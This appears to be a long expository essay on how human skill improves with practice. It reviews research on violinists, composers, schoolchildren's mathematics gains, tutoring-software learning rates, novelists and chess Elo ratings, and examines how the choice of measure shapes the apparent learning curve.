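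Practice explained 26 per cent of the variation in performance, compared with 48 per cent in the Berlin study. That is still a lot, and close to the 23 per cent average that an earlier meta-analysis found for music. Counting only practice that a teacher had designed, which is how Ericsson sometimes defined deliberate practice, did not strengthen the theory, because it explained 23 per cent.

Macnamara and Maitra suggest that bias or chance may have inflated the Berlin result. They also consider that their own violinists may have been more advanced. The Cleveland students had successfully entered an average of more than eight competitions each, compared with about one in Berlin, and practice may matter less at higher levels. An earlier meta-analysis by Macnamara and colleagues found this pattern in sport, where accumulated practice helped explain differences among club and regional athletes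 but did not reliably explain differences among elite athletes.

A flattening learning curve would produce that pattern. If violinists improve little between 8,000 and 10,000 hours of practice, then who plays best among those who have all practiced about that much will depend mostly on talent, teaching or luck. But the pattern would also appear if each violinist improved at a steady rate per hour and some improved much faster than others. The totals for Cleveland's best group ranged from about 4,000 to nearly 15,000 hours, so large differences in rate are plausible. Researchers would have to test the same violinists repeatedly over many years to distinguish between the two explanations.

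### Composers and the ten-year rule

For composers, researchers have mostly counted years instead of hours. In 1973, Herbert Simon and William Chase observed that nobody had become a chess grandmaster with less than about a decade of intense preparation. Ericsson and colleagues extended this "ten-year rule" to music, mathematics and several sports. They also noted a gap of about ten years between the first and the greatest works of nineteenth-century authors.

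In 1981, the psychologist John Hayes looked at how long composers took to write their first outstanding piece after they started studying music. The average was about 20 years. Hayes attributed this to how much a composer has to learn, including the timbres of the instruments and the sound, look and feel of chords and keys.

Childhood alone doesn't account for composers' long delay before writing a masterpiece. If they waited only because small children can't write masterpieces, however fast they learn, the youngest starters should have waited longest. Ericsson and colleagues report that those who started before age six waited 16.5 years, compared with 22 years for those who started between six and nine and 21.5 years for those who started after ten. The early starters may have had other advantages, such as musical parents, so the figures don't prove that starting early speeds up learning.

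In a 1991 study of 120 classical composers, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found that the time they took to produce a first "hit" varied widely. According to Econlib, composers who had a hit soon after their first composition also tended to produce more in their best year and over their lifetimes, and to have a higher reputation after death. *Your Big Doubts* treats the composers who succeeded quickly as the most talented.

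We can't infer the shape of the learning curve from any of this, because a first masterpiece marks only when a composer crosses a threshold. Composers could reach it in the same year along very different curves, like the invented pianists who finished with similar scores.

A composer may wait a long time for a first hit even without improving. Suppose a fully trained composer writes one piece a year, and each piece has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a hit. The average wait is 20 years. A composer who writes four pieces a year, with the same chance for each, waits five years on average and ends up with more hits. This difference in output would reproduce the link Simonton found between early success, high output and lasting reputation. Real composers surely improve, but the length of the wait is a poor measure of how much.

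The samples also leave out people who never wrote a notable piece, even if they studied music for forty years. Hayes's average of 20 years is therefore the typical wait only for those who eventually wrote one. For music students in general, the figure would be much longer or meaningless.

### What the musicians add to the argument

Evidence from music strongly supports the premise that human skill develops gradually. Even gifted students with excellent teachers take a decade or more to reach a professional level. Each further step probably takes more practice than the last, but the evidence for this comes mainly from practice hours recalled from memory and from rankings, which don't measure how much skill separates one rank from the next.

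There is also little reason to think that these musicians were approaching a fixed ceiling. When Tchaikovsky asked two of the greatest violinists of the day to perform his violin concerto, both refused because they considered it unplayable. The concerto is now part of the standard repertoire for elite violinists, and Ericsson and colleagues attribute this change to better training.

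## How do mathematicians improve?

A mathematical answer is usually right or wrong, so researchers can score it more easily than a violin performance. But a test that suits a seven-year-old is useless for a professor, and nobody has built a scale that covers both. School tests measure how much pupils improve in a year, and tutoring software records how they learn single skills. Research mathematicians have only their career records, which measure improvement much less precisely.

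### Yearly gains at school

Hill, Bloom and colleagues (2007), in *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research*, compared the average scores of neighbouring grades on six mathematics tests and seven reading tests, using the national samples on which American test publishers base their norms. They divided each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread within a grade. American children usually start kindergarten at five and finish Grade 12 at about eighteen.

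| Step | Gain in mathematics (standard deviations) | Margin of error | Gain in reading (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten to Grade 1 | 1.14 | ±0.22 | 1.52 |
| Grade 1 to 2 | 1.03 | ±0.11 | 0.97 |
| Grade 2 to 3 | 0.89 | ±0.12 | 0.60 |
| Grade 3 to 4 | 0.52 | ±0.11 | 0.36 |
| Grade 4 to 5 | 0.56 | ±0.08 | 0.40 |
| Grade 5 to 6 | 0.41 | ±0.06 | 0.32 |
| Grade 6 to 7 | 0.30 | ±0.05 | 0.23 |
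| Grade 7 to 8 | 0.32 | ±0.03 | 0.26 |
| Grade 8 to 9 | 0.22 | ±0.08 | 0.24 |
| Grade 9 to 10 | 0.25 | ±0.05 | 0.19 |
| Grade 10 to 11 | 0.14 | ±0.12 | 0.19 |
| Grade 11 to 12 | 0.01 | ±0.11 | 0.06 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average child at the end of Grade 1 would outscore about 87 per cent of children at the end of kindergarten. The average student at the end of Grade 12 would outscore only about half of students at the end of Grade 11.

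Scammacca, Fall and Roberts (2015), in *Benchmarks for Expected Annual Academic Growth for Students in the Bottom Quartile*, found that yearly gains also decline among the lowest-scoring quarter of students. Strong pupils' gains might shrink because they run out of hard questions, but students in the lowest quarter should have plenty of questions left to get right.

Dividing by the standard deviation is a more serious problem, because it could make the table look much as it does even if no child had slowed down. Suppose every child learns at a steady pace, with the slow ones gaining 6 points a year and the fast ones 14. They are 8 points apart after one year and 80 after ten. The average child still gains 10 points a year, but the spread has grown tenfold, so the same gain measured in standard deviations is a tenth of what it was.

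Whether scores spread out in this way depends on the test. Publishers put tests of different difficulty on one common scale so that a nine-year-old can be compared with a thirteen-year-old. Dadey and Briggs (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments*, note that past research on such scales often found scores bunching together in the higher grades instead. Bunching would make late gains look larger, so the true slowdown would be steeper than the table suggests. *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* describes eight scales built from the same Colorado reading tests. Growth slowed on all eight, with little sign of bunching, but the pattern of growth depended on how far the statisticians' choices had stretched or compressed the scale.

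Even after settling on a scale, researchers have to choose which spread in scores to divide a gain by. Bloom, Hill and colleagues (2008), in *Performance Trajectories and Performance Gaps as Achievement Effect-Size Benchmarks for Educational Interventions*, point out that scores can vary more than twice as much between individual students as between school averages. The same gain would then look more than twice as large if divided by the spread between schools. This can't explain the decline in the table, which uses the spread between individual students throughout, but it does mean that a figure like 0.25 is hard to interpret without knowing which spread was used.

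The curriculum adds to the uncertainty, because schools may teach older students material the tests don't cover. A student who spends Grade 12 on calculus may gain almost nothing on a test of algebra and percentages. The gains are also net of what students forget, including over the summer, so a small gain doesn't necessarily mean they learned little.

Dropouts are less of a concern because if the weakest students leave, the average rises without anyone learning anything, which would hide a slowdown rather than create one. Hill and colleagues also compared their results with records that tracked individual students from year to year in several large urban districts. The gains matched except between Grades 9 and 10, when many students leave school.

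### One skill at a time

Tutoring software avoids the problem of a changing curriculum by recording every attempt at a particular skill. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) analysed 1.3 million answers from 6,946 students, from older primary-school children to undergraduates. Of the 27 data sets, 16 came from mathematics. The researchers divided each course into small skills. For example, working out 2 × 8 − 30 can count as two skills, multiplication and subtraction with a negative answer. Most students had already heard a lecture or read about the topic, and the software gave them feedback on every mistake.

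The researchers' model treats each student's progress on a skill as a straight line in log-odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bT,

where p is the chance of a correct answer, T is the number of earlier attempts at that skill, a is the starting level and b is the learning rate. Both a and b combine an overall average with one adjustment for the student and another for the skill.

The researchers had hoped to identify fast learners and find out how they learned so quickly, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*. The typical student started at about 65 per cent correct, gained 0.09 in log-odds per attempt, which the paper converts to about 2.5 percentage points, and needed about seven attempts to reach 80 per cent. Starting levels varied widely. A typical student in the lower half began at 55 per cent and needed 13 attempts to reach 80, while one in the upper half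 began at 75 per cent and needed fewer than four. But assuming the same starting level, a typical slower learner needed 7.9 attempts and a typical faster one 6.9.

A straight line in log-odds is an S-curve in percentages. If log-odds rise by 0.09 per attempt, students take nine attempts to go from 80 to 90 per cent, and about eight to go from 90 to 95 or from 95 to 97.5. Near the top, they would halve their remaining errors about every eight attempts, so their scores would approach 100 per cent exponentially. The data don't confirm this pattern, because the model assumes a straight line in log-odds however students actually improve.

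Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, refitted the model to the same data using only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. The average learning rate rose in 18 of the 20 data sets they could compare, and its median rose from 0.088 to 0.126. So learning may slow with practice even when measured in log-odds. Some of the change may instead arise because many programs move students on once they have mastered a skill, which leaves more struggling students in the long records. In one online course, the 16 per cent of practice records that ran beyond ten attempts contained 80 per cent of the answers.

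### Are learning rates really so similar?

The cut to ten attempts had a larger effect on the finding that made the 2023 paper famous. The estimated spread in students' learning rates rose by a median of 118 per cent, while the spread in starting levels hardly changed. Lee and colleagues leave open whether students learn at very different rates. They regard neither estimate as the true one, because both fit a straight line to learning that probably follows a curve.

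In *Critique of Paper*, the mathematics teacher Justin Skycak raises a more basic objection. The model counts everything a student knows at the first attempt as a starting level, including what they just learned in the lesson. Suppose one student leaves the lesson at 75 per cent accuracy and reaches 80 after three or four questions, while another leaves at 55 per cent and needs thirteen questions to reach 80. Most teachers would call the first student a faster learner, but the model treats the two as nearly equal because their log-odds rise by about 0.08 and 0.09 per question.

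Skycak supports this with the case of a boy he taught calculus in weekly conversations. The boy solved about 400 problems, not counting a few practice exams, and got the top mark of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam. Five students in Skycak's accelerated school class each answered about 4,000 questions and averaged 3.6. The boy is only one child, unusually gifted, and he had already been discussing mathematics with Skycak for three years. But he is the kind of person who might become a research mathematician, and an average over thousands of ordinary students would obscure results like his.

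Skycak also argues that students at the 75th percentile learn twice as fast per attempt as those at the 25th. That seems too high, because the gap between the two was typically 0.018 and the average rate was 0.09, which puts the faster students about 20 per cent ahead.

Two education companies have since repeated the analysis on their own products. *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* (Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, 2024) studied more than 15,000 students on six geometry topics and also found small differences in learning rate, although in the topic where students differed most, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was about a quarter of the average rate. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, 2026) found that 7,161 users of a study app needed a median of 7.2 attempts to reach 80 per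 cent, and that their learning rates varied little. The app chose exercises largely at random instead of giving more practice to people who struggled, which removes one of the distortions in the older data.

Neither replication is conclusive. Both fit straight lines, and the app's typical user contributed data on only three skills. A model of this kind pulls its estimate for a person towards the average when it has little data on them, which can make people look more alike than they are.

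The pattern extends beyond mathematics lessons. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* draws on more than 612,000 student interactions with an online chemistry course. Students with weaker mathematics started lower on math-heavy topics but learned them at nearly the same rate as everyone else.

If each skill takes about seven attempts, a student's progress on any one skill will flatten, but their progress in mathematics as a whole will not. They will add skills at a constant rate, because the thousandth skill takes as many attempts as the tenth. The school tests seem to contradict this, but they compare a student's yearly progress with the spread among classmates, and they may miss much of what older students study. Nobody knows whether the number of attempts stays at seven over a whole education, because the software follows people through only one course. A skill in college algebra may also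 contain more than a skill in fractions.

### The path to research

Mathematicians don't take yearly tests after they leave university. Most studies of their careers relate an early measure of talent to a later measure of success and contain little information about the years between.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, has followed thousands of people who did exceptionally well as young adolescents on a university entrance exam. Scientific American reports that the study and a related centre for talented children at first took those who scored in the top 1 per cent, and that the mathematicians Terence Tao and Lenhard Ng both passed through the centre. Follow-ups decades later found that, even within this group, the higher someone had scored at about 13, the more likely they were to have a doctorate,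 scientific publications or patents.

Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule did a similar study of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students with six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), they traced people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point was associated with about 2.6 per cent more mathematical publications and 4.5 per cent more citations later. If these percentages compound, ten extra points would mean about 30 per cent more papers and 55 per cent more citations. However, contestants from poor countries published about a third less than contestants from rich countries with the same score, so opportunities after the age of eighteen also mattered a lot.

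These are strong results about who ends up at the top, but they fit almost any learning curve. Someone who is ahead of a peer at 13 and still ahead at 40 may have improved faster than the peer, at the same rate, or more slowly. As with the violinists, only repeated tests of the same people could show which.

William Gustin studied mathematicians' development more directly by interviewing about twenty outstanding American research mathematicians for Benjamin Bloom's project *Developing Talent in Young People* (1985). They described a long development that began with curiosity and encouragement at home, continued with serious study, much of it independent, and led to research among experts at graduate school. Few had seemed destined for mathematics as small children. This suggests that they improved gradually, but they were recalling events from decades earlier. Gustin also interviewed only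 people who had succeeded, and many children with similar homes and teachers presumably did not become mathematicians.

*The Development Into the Mathematically Talented* divides mathematical talent into seven levels and describes the effort needed to move from each level to the next as enormous. Like music grades, the levels rank people without showing how far apart they are. The paper also discusses the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who had good schooling and worked carefully through a comprehensive advanced textbook, although people often describe him as entirely self-taught. Even his career is therefore weak evidence that a great mathematician can skip the slow preparation.

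Researchers usually measure mathematicians' improvement after training by their output. In *Age and Scientific Performance* (1979), the sociologist Stephen Cole followed mathematicians who had earned their doctorates between 1947 and 1950 and found no evidence that their productivity declined with age. This contrasts with the mathematician G. H. Hardy's 1940 claim that mathematics is a young man's game. The Fields Medal draws attention to early achievements because only people under 40 can receive it.

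A mathematician's skill can grow, stay the same or decline while their output stays flat, so counting papers can't show which has happened. Someone who publishes two papers a year at both 30 and 55 may be tackling much harder problems at 55. They may instead be no better than before, but benefit from a larger network of collaborators. Their skill could even have declined, with experience in choosing problems making up for it.

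### Sudden insight

Mathematicians often describe their progress as sudden. Henri Poincaré recalled that, after a period of hard work on a class of functions, a central idea came to him as he stepped onto a bus, when he wasn't thinking about mathematics. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, announced a proof in 1993 and then learned that it had a gap. He tried to repair it for more than a year, and one morning in September 1994 he suddenly saw how to do it.

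Poincaré and Wiles each solved their problem in a moment, but neither became a much better mathematician that day. Poincaré could recognise the idea on the bus because he already knew the two areas of mathematics it connected, and Wiles's repair used a method he had studied and abandoned years earlier.

Steady improvement can produce a jump of this kind by itself. A twenty-step proof is correct only if every step is right. If a student gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, the whole proof succeeds about 1 per cent of the time. At the typical rate in the tutoring data, nine more attempts at each skill would bring the student to 90 per cent per step and 12 per cent for the whole proof. Another sixteen or so would bring them to 97.5 per cent per step and 60 per cent for the proof. The student improves at a constant rate in log-odds, but goes from almost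 always failing to usually succeeding. Luck can also produce a jump without any change in skill, as it can for a composer waiting for a first hit.

A sudden success doesn't always last. *A Solution to the Measurement Problem in the Idiographic Approach* examines repeated answers to the same sums in practice software. In about 30 per cent of the series for addition, every wrong answer was followed by a right one, as if the learner had suddenly understood. But in 20 per cent, every right answer was followed by a wrong one. Some of these switches were probably lucky guesses or slips, and others may have come from changes of method like those in the experiments on mental arithmetic.

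A list of solved problems is therefore a poor guide to the shape of a mathematician's learning curve. A mathematician can add nothing to the list for years and then make a breakthrough, even though their skill has been rising slowly or has not changed. The same caution applies to judging AI systems' progress by the famous conjectures those systems have proved.

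## How do writers improve?

Whether one novel is better than another depends partly on who reads it, unlike whether a proof is correct. Researchers therefore study writers by counting the years before a celebrated book, asking judges to score essays, or checking whether people keep reading. Writing has the weakest learning-curve data of the three fields. The evidence that writers improve slowly is much stronger than the evidence for any particular shape of curve.

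### Telling, transforming and crafting

*Training writing skills* (Kellogg, 2008) divides a writer's development into three stages. Children start with "knowledge-telling", where they think of something to say and write it down. Older students progress to "knowledge-transforming", where rereading a draft changes what they think as well as what they have written. Some adults, mostly professionals, reach "knowledge-crafting", where they also shape the text around how a reader will understand it.

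Kellogg explains this order by the limits of working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and use at once. A six-year-old writing a story mostly keeps track of their own ideas and is only partly aware of what the text says. To transform knowledge, a writer must keep both the ideas and the text in mind and notice where they differ. Crafting adds an imagined reader's interpretation, and the writer has to keep all three in mind while planning, composing sentences and revising. A 12-year-old may know that somebody else will read the story but forget about that reader while working on the next sentence.

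Experiments show that writing uses a lot of attention. In a 1967 experiment, people tried to write something interesting while repeatedly deciding whether to press a pedal with their left or right foot. As the decisions came faster, their sentences became shorter and then ungrammatical. Eventually they could only repeat a single word, and then a single letter.

It is less clear that working memory holds writers back over the years. College students tend to revise by swapping words, while professionals reorganise whole arguments. Yet Kellogg reports that students revised better after just eight minutes of instruction to look at the text as a whole. Kellogg infers that they already knew how to do this but had no attention to spare for it. They may instead have thought the assignment didn't require it.

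The estimate of two decades or more comes from adding up the stages. By the age of 14 to 16, children have spent about ten years on handwriting, spelling and telling what they know. Kellogg allows roughly another ten to become good at transforming it. Crafting probably takes several more years, Kellogg thinks, but nobody knows how long, and Kellogg calls this part of the theory "more speculative". A diagram in the paper shows skill rising smoothly with practice, but the curve is not plotted from measurements.

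Learning to write may take those two decades partly because the brain is still maturing. The frontal regions, which help control attention, are more developed at 23 to 30 than at 12 to 16. Almost all writers learn while their brains are maturing, so the timetable doesn't show how much of their improvement comes from practice and how much from age. Researchers would have to follow people who started writing as adults to separate the two effects.

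### From first book to best book

*Ten Years to Expertise, Many More to Greatness* (Kaufman and Kaufman, 2007) measured how long after their first publication novelists wrote their best book. It used a guide to contemporary authors from the online magazine Salon, whose staff had picked a best work for nearly every writer. The sample was 215 fiction writers, most of them still alive.

The writers published their first work at an average age of 32.8 and their best at 43.4, a gap of 10.6 years. But ten years is a poor guide to any one novelist's career, because the gap ranged from 0 to 45 years. For 37 writers, including Joseph Heller with *Catch-22*, the first work was also the best. Among the other 178, the gap averaged 12.8 years, and only 23 of them produced their best work between nine and eleven years after their debut.

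The Kaufmans suggest that creative greatness may take a second decade, after the ten years needed to become an expert under the ten-year rule. However, they had no record of how long the writers had practised before publishing. In their data, Norman Mailer's best work came 11 years after his first, but Kellogg quotes Mailer's estimate that he had written more than half a million words before *The Naked and the Dead*, his first novel.

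As with composers' first hits, a ten-year gap between a novelist's first book and best book could appear even if novelists stopped improving once they were published. Suppose a novelist publishes eleven books, one every two years, and critics are equally likely to choose any of them as the best. The average gap is then ten years. Under this assumption, writers with longer careers and more books would have longer gaps, and Kaufman and Kaufman did find longer gaps among writers with more works (a correlation of 0.36). Most novelists probably do get better, but the date of their best book is weak evidence of it. Scientific American's *Creativity Is Much More Than 10,000 Hours of Deliberate Practice* points out that creators often follow a masterpiece with a very unpopular work, which would be odd if each book reflected only the author's skill at the time.

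Including living writers makes the gap look shorter, because some of them have yet to write their best book. Earlier research by Dean Keith Simonton, mostly on dead writers, put the average novelist's peak at 27.1 years into their career.

Poets' careers show a similar pattern, though measured from a different starting point. *Cognitive Processes in Creativity* (Hayes, 1990) describes a 1988 study by Wishbow of 66 eminent poets, which counted a poem as notable if it appeared in the *Norton Anthology of Poetry*. None of the poets wrote a notable poem in the first five years of their careers, and 55 wrote none in the first ten. Kellogg explains that Wishbow counted from roughly when the poets began reading and writing poetry, so these years include the apprenticeship that the Kaufmans couldn't see. But a poet who began at eight would be only 18 after ten years, and anthologies contain few poems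 by people that young, so the delay may partly reflect age.

In both studies, the choice of best work depends on reputation. Hayes warns that expert judgments are highly subjective and influenced by a creator's standing. This could bias the gap in either direction. A famous debut may overshadow better later books, while a well-known novelist's tenth book gets reviews that the first never had. Both samples also leave out everyone who wrote for decades without success.

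Writers' output is easier to count than the quality of their work. Isaac Asimov wrote more than 500 books, and the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* notes that the first 100 took a considerable time. According to Ohlsson's *The Learning Curve for Writing Books* (1992), Asimov's career followed the same kind of curve as laboratory practice. The choice of measure matters, as it did for mental arithmetic measured in seconds or in sums per minute. The time Asimov needed per book fell by smaller and smaller amounts, while the number of books he wrote per year rose. Neither measure shows whether the books improved. Famous authors also find publishers more easily, and one extraordinarily productive writer can't represent writers in general.

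### Scoring student essays

Judges who don't know whose work they are reading can't be swayed by the writer's reputation. Oppenheimer, Zaromb and colleagues (2017), in *Improvement of Writing Skills During College*, used such judges to score essays by undergraduates at Rice University in Texas. One of the researchers said they took random samples of students, compared students from all four years on a single day, and also followed particular students through their degrees (Lake Tahoe News, 2017). The study ran for nine years and covered expository and persuasive writing (eCampus News, 2017). Scores rose by about 7 per cent from the first year to the fourth, or a little over 2 per cent a year.

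How small that percentage sounds depends on where the scale starts. If the average essay rose from 4.0 to 4.28 on a scale of 1 to 6, the gain would be 7 per cent. If the same six levels were numbered 0 to 5, the average would rise from 3.0 to 3.28, a gain of 9 per cent. A total for the whole degree also doesn't show whether students gained more at the beginning or at the end.

Students' writing doesn't always improve just by their being at university. Kellogg describes a study of accounting students who took four writing-intensive courses in their last two years and improved significantly. Students in other subjects who didn't take the courses got slightly worse over the same period.

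Judges can disagree about the same essay. The Texas Education Agency (2018) tried to use portfolios of students' writing to measure their growth over a school year, but the raters never agreed as closely as those who marked the regular state test. Random disagreement averages out over enough students, but it could easily hide a single student's gain of 2 per cent a year, which makes individual learning curves very hard to draw.

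Standards can shift as well. At Hamilton College, evaluators scored about 1,100 papers over four years and added an item on "complexity of intellectual reach" when they began to assess more advanced work. It is reasonable to expect more of older students, but a changing standard makes it harder to tell how much they have improved.

A computer can apply the same standard every time. Digital Promise's *Automated Essay Scoring in Middle School Writing* (2023) used AI-generated scores to follow 3,233 American pupils in Grades 7 and 8 through one school year. But the pupils were revising their drafts in response to the software's scores and feedback, so some may have learned what raises the software's scores, which isn't necessarily what a human reader would enjoy.

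### Novelists on a Chinese platform

The most detailed curve comes from commercial fiction. *Learning in Creative Tasks* (Zhong, 2024) studied 57,206 books by 6,561 authors on one of China's largest online publishing platforms. Writers upload their novels chapter by chapter. Readers get the first 20 to 30 chapters free and then pay a fixed price per thousand characters. Zhong measured quality by reader retention, which is the number of clicks on the tenth paid chapter divided by the number on the first free one. Retention averaged about 13 per cent. It is a better measure of quality than a simple follower count, which can grow over the years even if an author's writing doesn't improve.

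Zhong compared each author's books with one another. By the time an author had written five million characters, retention had risen by 7.6 per cent of its starting rate, so an author who began by keeping 13 readers in a hundred would now keep 14. Five million characters is nearly six times the length of *The Count of Monte Cristo* in Chinese. Even the most prolific tenth of authors need three to five years to write that much, and at the median author's pace it would take about ten. By contrast, workers on a car assembly line cut their defects by two-thirds in eight weeks, according to a study Zhong cites.

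The fitted curve has the form

ln R = c + 0.0455 · ln E,

where R is retention, E is the number of characters written before the book, in millions, and c covers everything else, such as the author's talent and the book's genre. Each doubling of experience raises retention by about 3 per cent. Going from one million characters to two therefore brings the same percentage gain as going from four million to eight.

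Beginners don't quite fit this formula. In a version with a separate learning rate for beginners, retention rose by 1.6 per cent between half a million and one million characters, and by 2.4 per cent over the next half million. Among 4,608 authors with at least five books, the second book was not clearly better than the first, but the fourth was better almost across the board. This looks like the slow start that Evans and colleagues found in laboratory tasks.

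The evidence that beginners improve slowly is weaker than the evidence that writers improve overall. When Zhong defined beginners as authors with less than two years on the platform, instead of those with less than a million characters written, the gap between their learning rate and everyone else's almost disappeared. Luck could also explain part of the slow start. People whose first novel does unusually well are more likely to keep writing and attract a following, and their second novel will tend to be more ordinary even if they have learned something in between.

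Authors who started with lower retention improved more. Those whose first book was in the bottom quarter raised retention by 16.1 per cent over five million characters. The next two quarters gained 7.4 and 3.6 per cent, and the top quarter gained nothing measurable. The strongest beginners may have practised elsewhere before joining the platform. If so, Zhong's data starts partway along their learning curves.

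These authors' books improved with experience, even when Zhong took writing speed into account. But unlike Asimov, the authors got slower. Experienced authors wrote fewer characters a day than new ones, so measuring only output would have suggested that practice made them worse.

Retention measures whether people keep paying to read, so an author could raise it by learning to end chapters on a cliffhanger. Zhong did test whether authors were copying popular themes, and found that after 377 hugely successful books came out, other authors in the same genre used those books' keywords no more often than before. Copying bestsellers therefore probably explains little of the improvement.

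A third of the authors who had signed a contract with the platform had worked on only one novel. Zhong repeated the analysis without authors who had since stopped writing, and the estimated improvement hardly changed. But the retention data covered only authors with more than 1,000 followers, and in early 2021 only one in seven authors who had finished a novel had that many. Nobody has measured how much the other six in seven improved, if at all.

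## What do chess ratings show, and does the shape depend on the scale?

Chess offers a check on the evidence from music, mathematics and writing. Federations have kept tournament results for decades, so researchers can follow the same player from childhood to middle age, and the result of a game doesn't depend on a judge's taste. The Elo rating also puts everyone from beginners to the world champion on a single scale. Players' ratings usually climb quickly at some stage and then level off. Whether their skill also improves more slowly depends on what a rating point measures.

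### How a rating works

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system in the 1950s by improving an earlier American one, according to the psychologist Robert Howard (2026), in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*. FIDE, the International Chess Federation, adopted it in 1970. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has the rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

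E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Dividing E by 1 − E gives A's odds:

E / (1 − E) = 10^((R_A − R_B)/400).

A lead of 400 rating points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 100 points means odds of about 1.78 to 1. A rating lead is the log-odds in different units, and one unit of natural log-odds equals about 174 points.

After each game, the federation changes a player's rating by K(S − E), where S is the player's actual score, E is the score expected from the two players' ratings, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. If K is 20, a player rated 2300 who beats one rated 2400 gains about 13 points. The higher-rated player would have gained about 7 for winning.

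Suppose a player starts at 1200, gains exactly 100 points a year and keeps playing the same opponent, whose rating stays at 1600.

| Year | Rating | Odds against the opponent | Expected score from 100 games | Change in expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1200 | 0.10 | 9.1 | – |
| 1 | 1300 | 0.18 | 15.1 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1400 | 0.32 | 24.0 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 1500 | 0.56 | 36.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 1600 | 1.00 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
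| 5 | 1700 | 1.78 | 64.0 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 1800 | 3.16 | 76.0 | 12.0 |
| 7 | 1900 | 5.62 | 84.9 | 8.9 |
| 8 | 2000 | 10.00 | 90.9 | 6.0 |

This player's progress is linear in rating points, exponential in odds and S-shaped in expected score. The odds grow by 78 per cent a year, or a hundredfold in eight years.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful. If FIDE added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, the predicted result of every game would stay the same, so a rise from 2000 to 2200 doesn't mean that a player has become 10 per cent better. Ratings are also relative to other players. If everyone improved equally, nobody's rating would change, so a player whose rating has been flat for ten years may have improved a good deal just to keep up.

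A player's rating can end up far from their real strength if they compete in a small, closed group. In 1997 Claude Bloodgood, an unknown American, rose to second place on the national list with a rating of 2789. He was in prison and had organised many events against a handful of low-rated prisoners. Howard cites an estimate that his real strength was 2300 at most. Such distortions are much less likely in large open tournaments, which mix players from many places.

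### Levelling off

*The Learning Curve for Chess Skill* (Howard, 2018) describes a study of 387 players who had joined FIDE's rating list by age 14 and played at least 750 rated games. Most were grandmasters, the highest title in chess. On average, the players came close to their limit after about 750 games. Some hardly improved after joining the list, perhaps because they had already spent years playing in national tournaments that FIDE didn't count.

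To get closer to the beginning of the curve, Howard then looked at players who had joined by the age of nine, played at least 1,000 games and gained at least 300 points. Only 23 people qualified. Their average rating closely followed the formula

rating = 1580 × (number of games)^0.069.

The table below uses this formula to convert the ratings into odds against an imaginary opponent whose rating stays at 2070, the average player's rating after 50 games.

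| Rated games | Rating | Points gained per 50 games since the row above | Odds against the opponent | Gain in odds per 50 games since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2070 | – | 1.0 | – |
| 100 | 2171 | 101 | 1.8 | 0.79 |
| 200 | 2277 | 53 | 3.3 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 2389 | 28 | 6.3 | 0.74 |
| 800 | 2506 | 15 | 12.3 | 0.76 |

These players' gains in rating points slowed to about a seventh of their early pace, so a plot of their ratings flattens sharply. But their odds rose by almost the same amount with every fifty games, which plots as very nearly a straight line.

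Neither is exponential growth. Even a straight line on the Elo scale would count as exponential growth, since a player whose odds of winning rose by a fixed percentage with every fifty games would gain a fixed number of rating points each time. The ratings of these 23 players bend well below such a line, even though Howard had left out everyone who made little progress.

Howard calls the formula a power law, but unlike the power law of practice in laboratory studies, it has no ceiling, so it can't describe a plateau. It also sometimes overshoots badly. Magnus Carlsen, who has reached the highest rating of any human player, improved so steeply in his first 199 rated games that a formula fitted to them predicted a rating of 3174 after 1,049 games. His actual rating was 2853. A 321-point error overestimates his odds against any given opponent more than sixfold. The formula did much better for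 the average of the 23 players, predicting 2536 from the first 199 games when the true figure was 2549.

Ordinary players seem to level off more sharply than the 23 young stars. A Belgian blogger who commented on Howard's article looked at the national records of more than 4,000 players and found a gain of about 60 points between 400 and 800 games. The formula for the young stars gives a gain of 117 points over the same range.

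By 2026 Howard had a larger group of 223 eventual grandmasters who had joined the list by age 12 and played at least 1,200 games. Their average rating rose fast and then levelled off. Players who never got beyond the lower title of international master followed the same pattern at lower ratings. The Russian grandmaster Igor Naumkin played 5,316 rated games, more than anyone else since FIDE began counting in 1985. His rating climbed to a plateau, fluctuated within a range for many games and then declined.

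The plateau can't be attributed to practice alone, because age probably accounts for part of it. Elo thought players peaked at about 35, but Howard reports that recent studies using computers to judge the quality of individual moves put the peak at around 30. A player who joins the list at ten and plays fifty rated games a year reaches 1,000 games at 30, just when age would be expected to bring a decline.

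### Children who speed up first

FIDE's list mainly shows the later part of a player's development. Until 1993, men needed a rating of 2205 to get onto it, a level most club players never reach. *Playing off the curve* (Gaschler, Progscha and colleagues, 2014) instead used the records of the German chess federation, where even school tournaments count. Beginners there usually start at around 800.

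Researchers selected the 1,383 players who entered the records between the ages of 6 and 20 and played in tournaments in each of their first ten years. They fitted a power law and an exponential approach to a limit to each player's first five years of ratings, then used both curves to predict the later years. The exponential fitted the first five years better for 88 per cent of players. It also predicted the later years better for 62 per cent, which is a harder test because fitting noise in the early ratings doesn't improve predictions.

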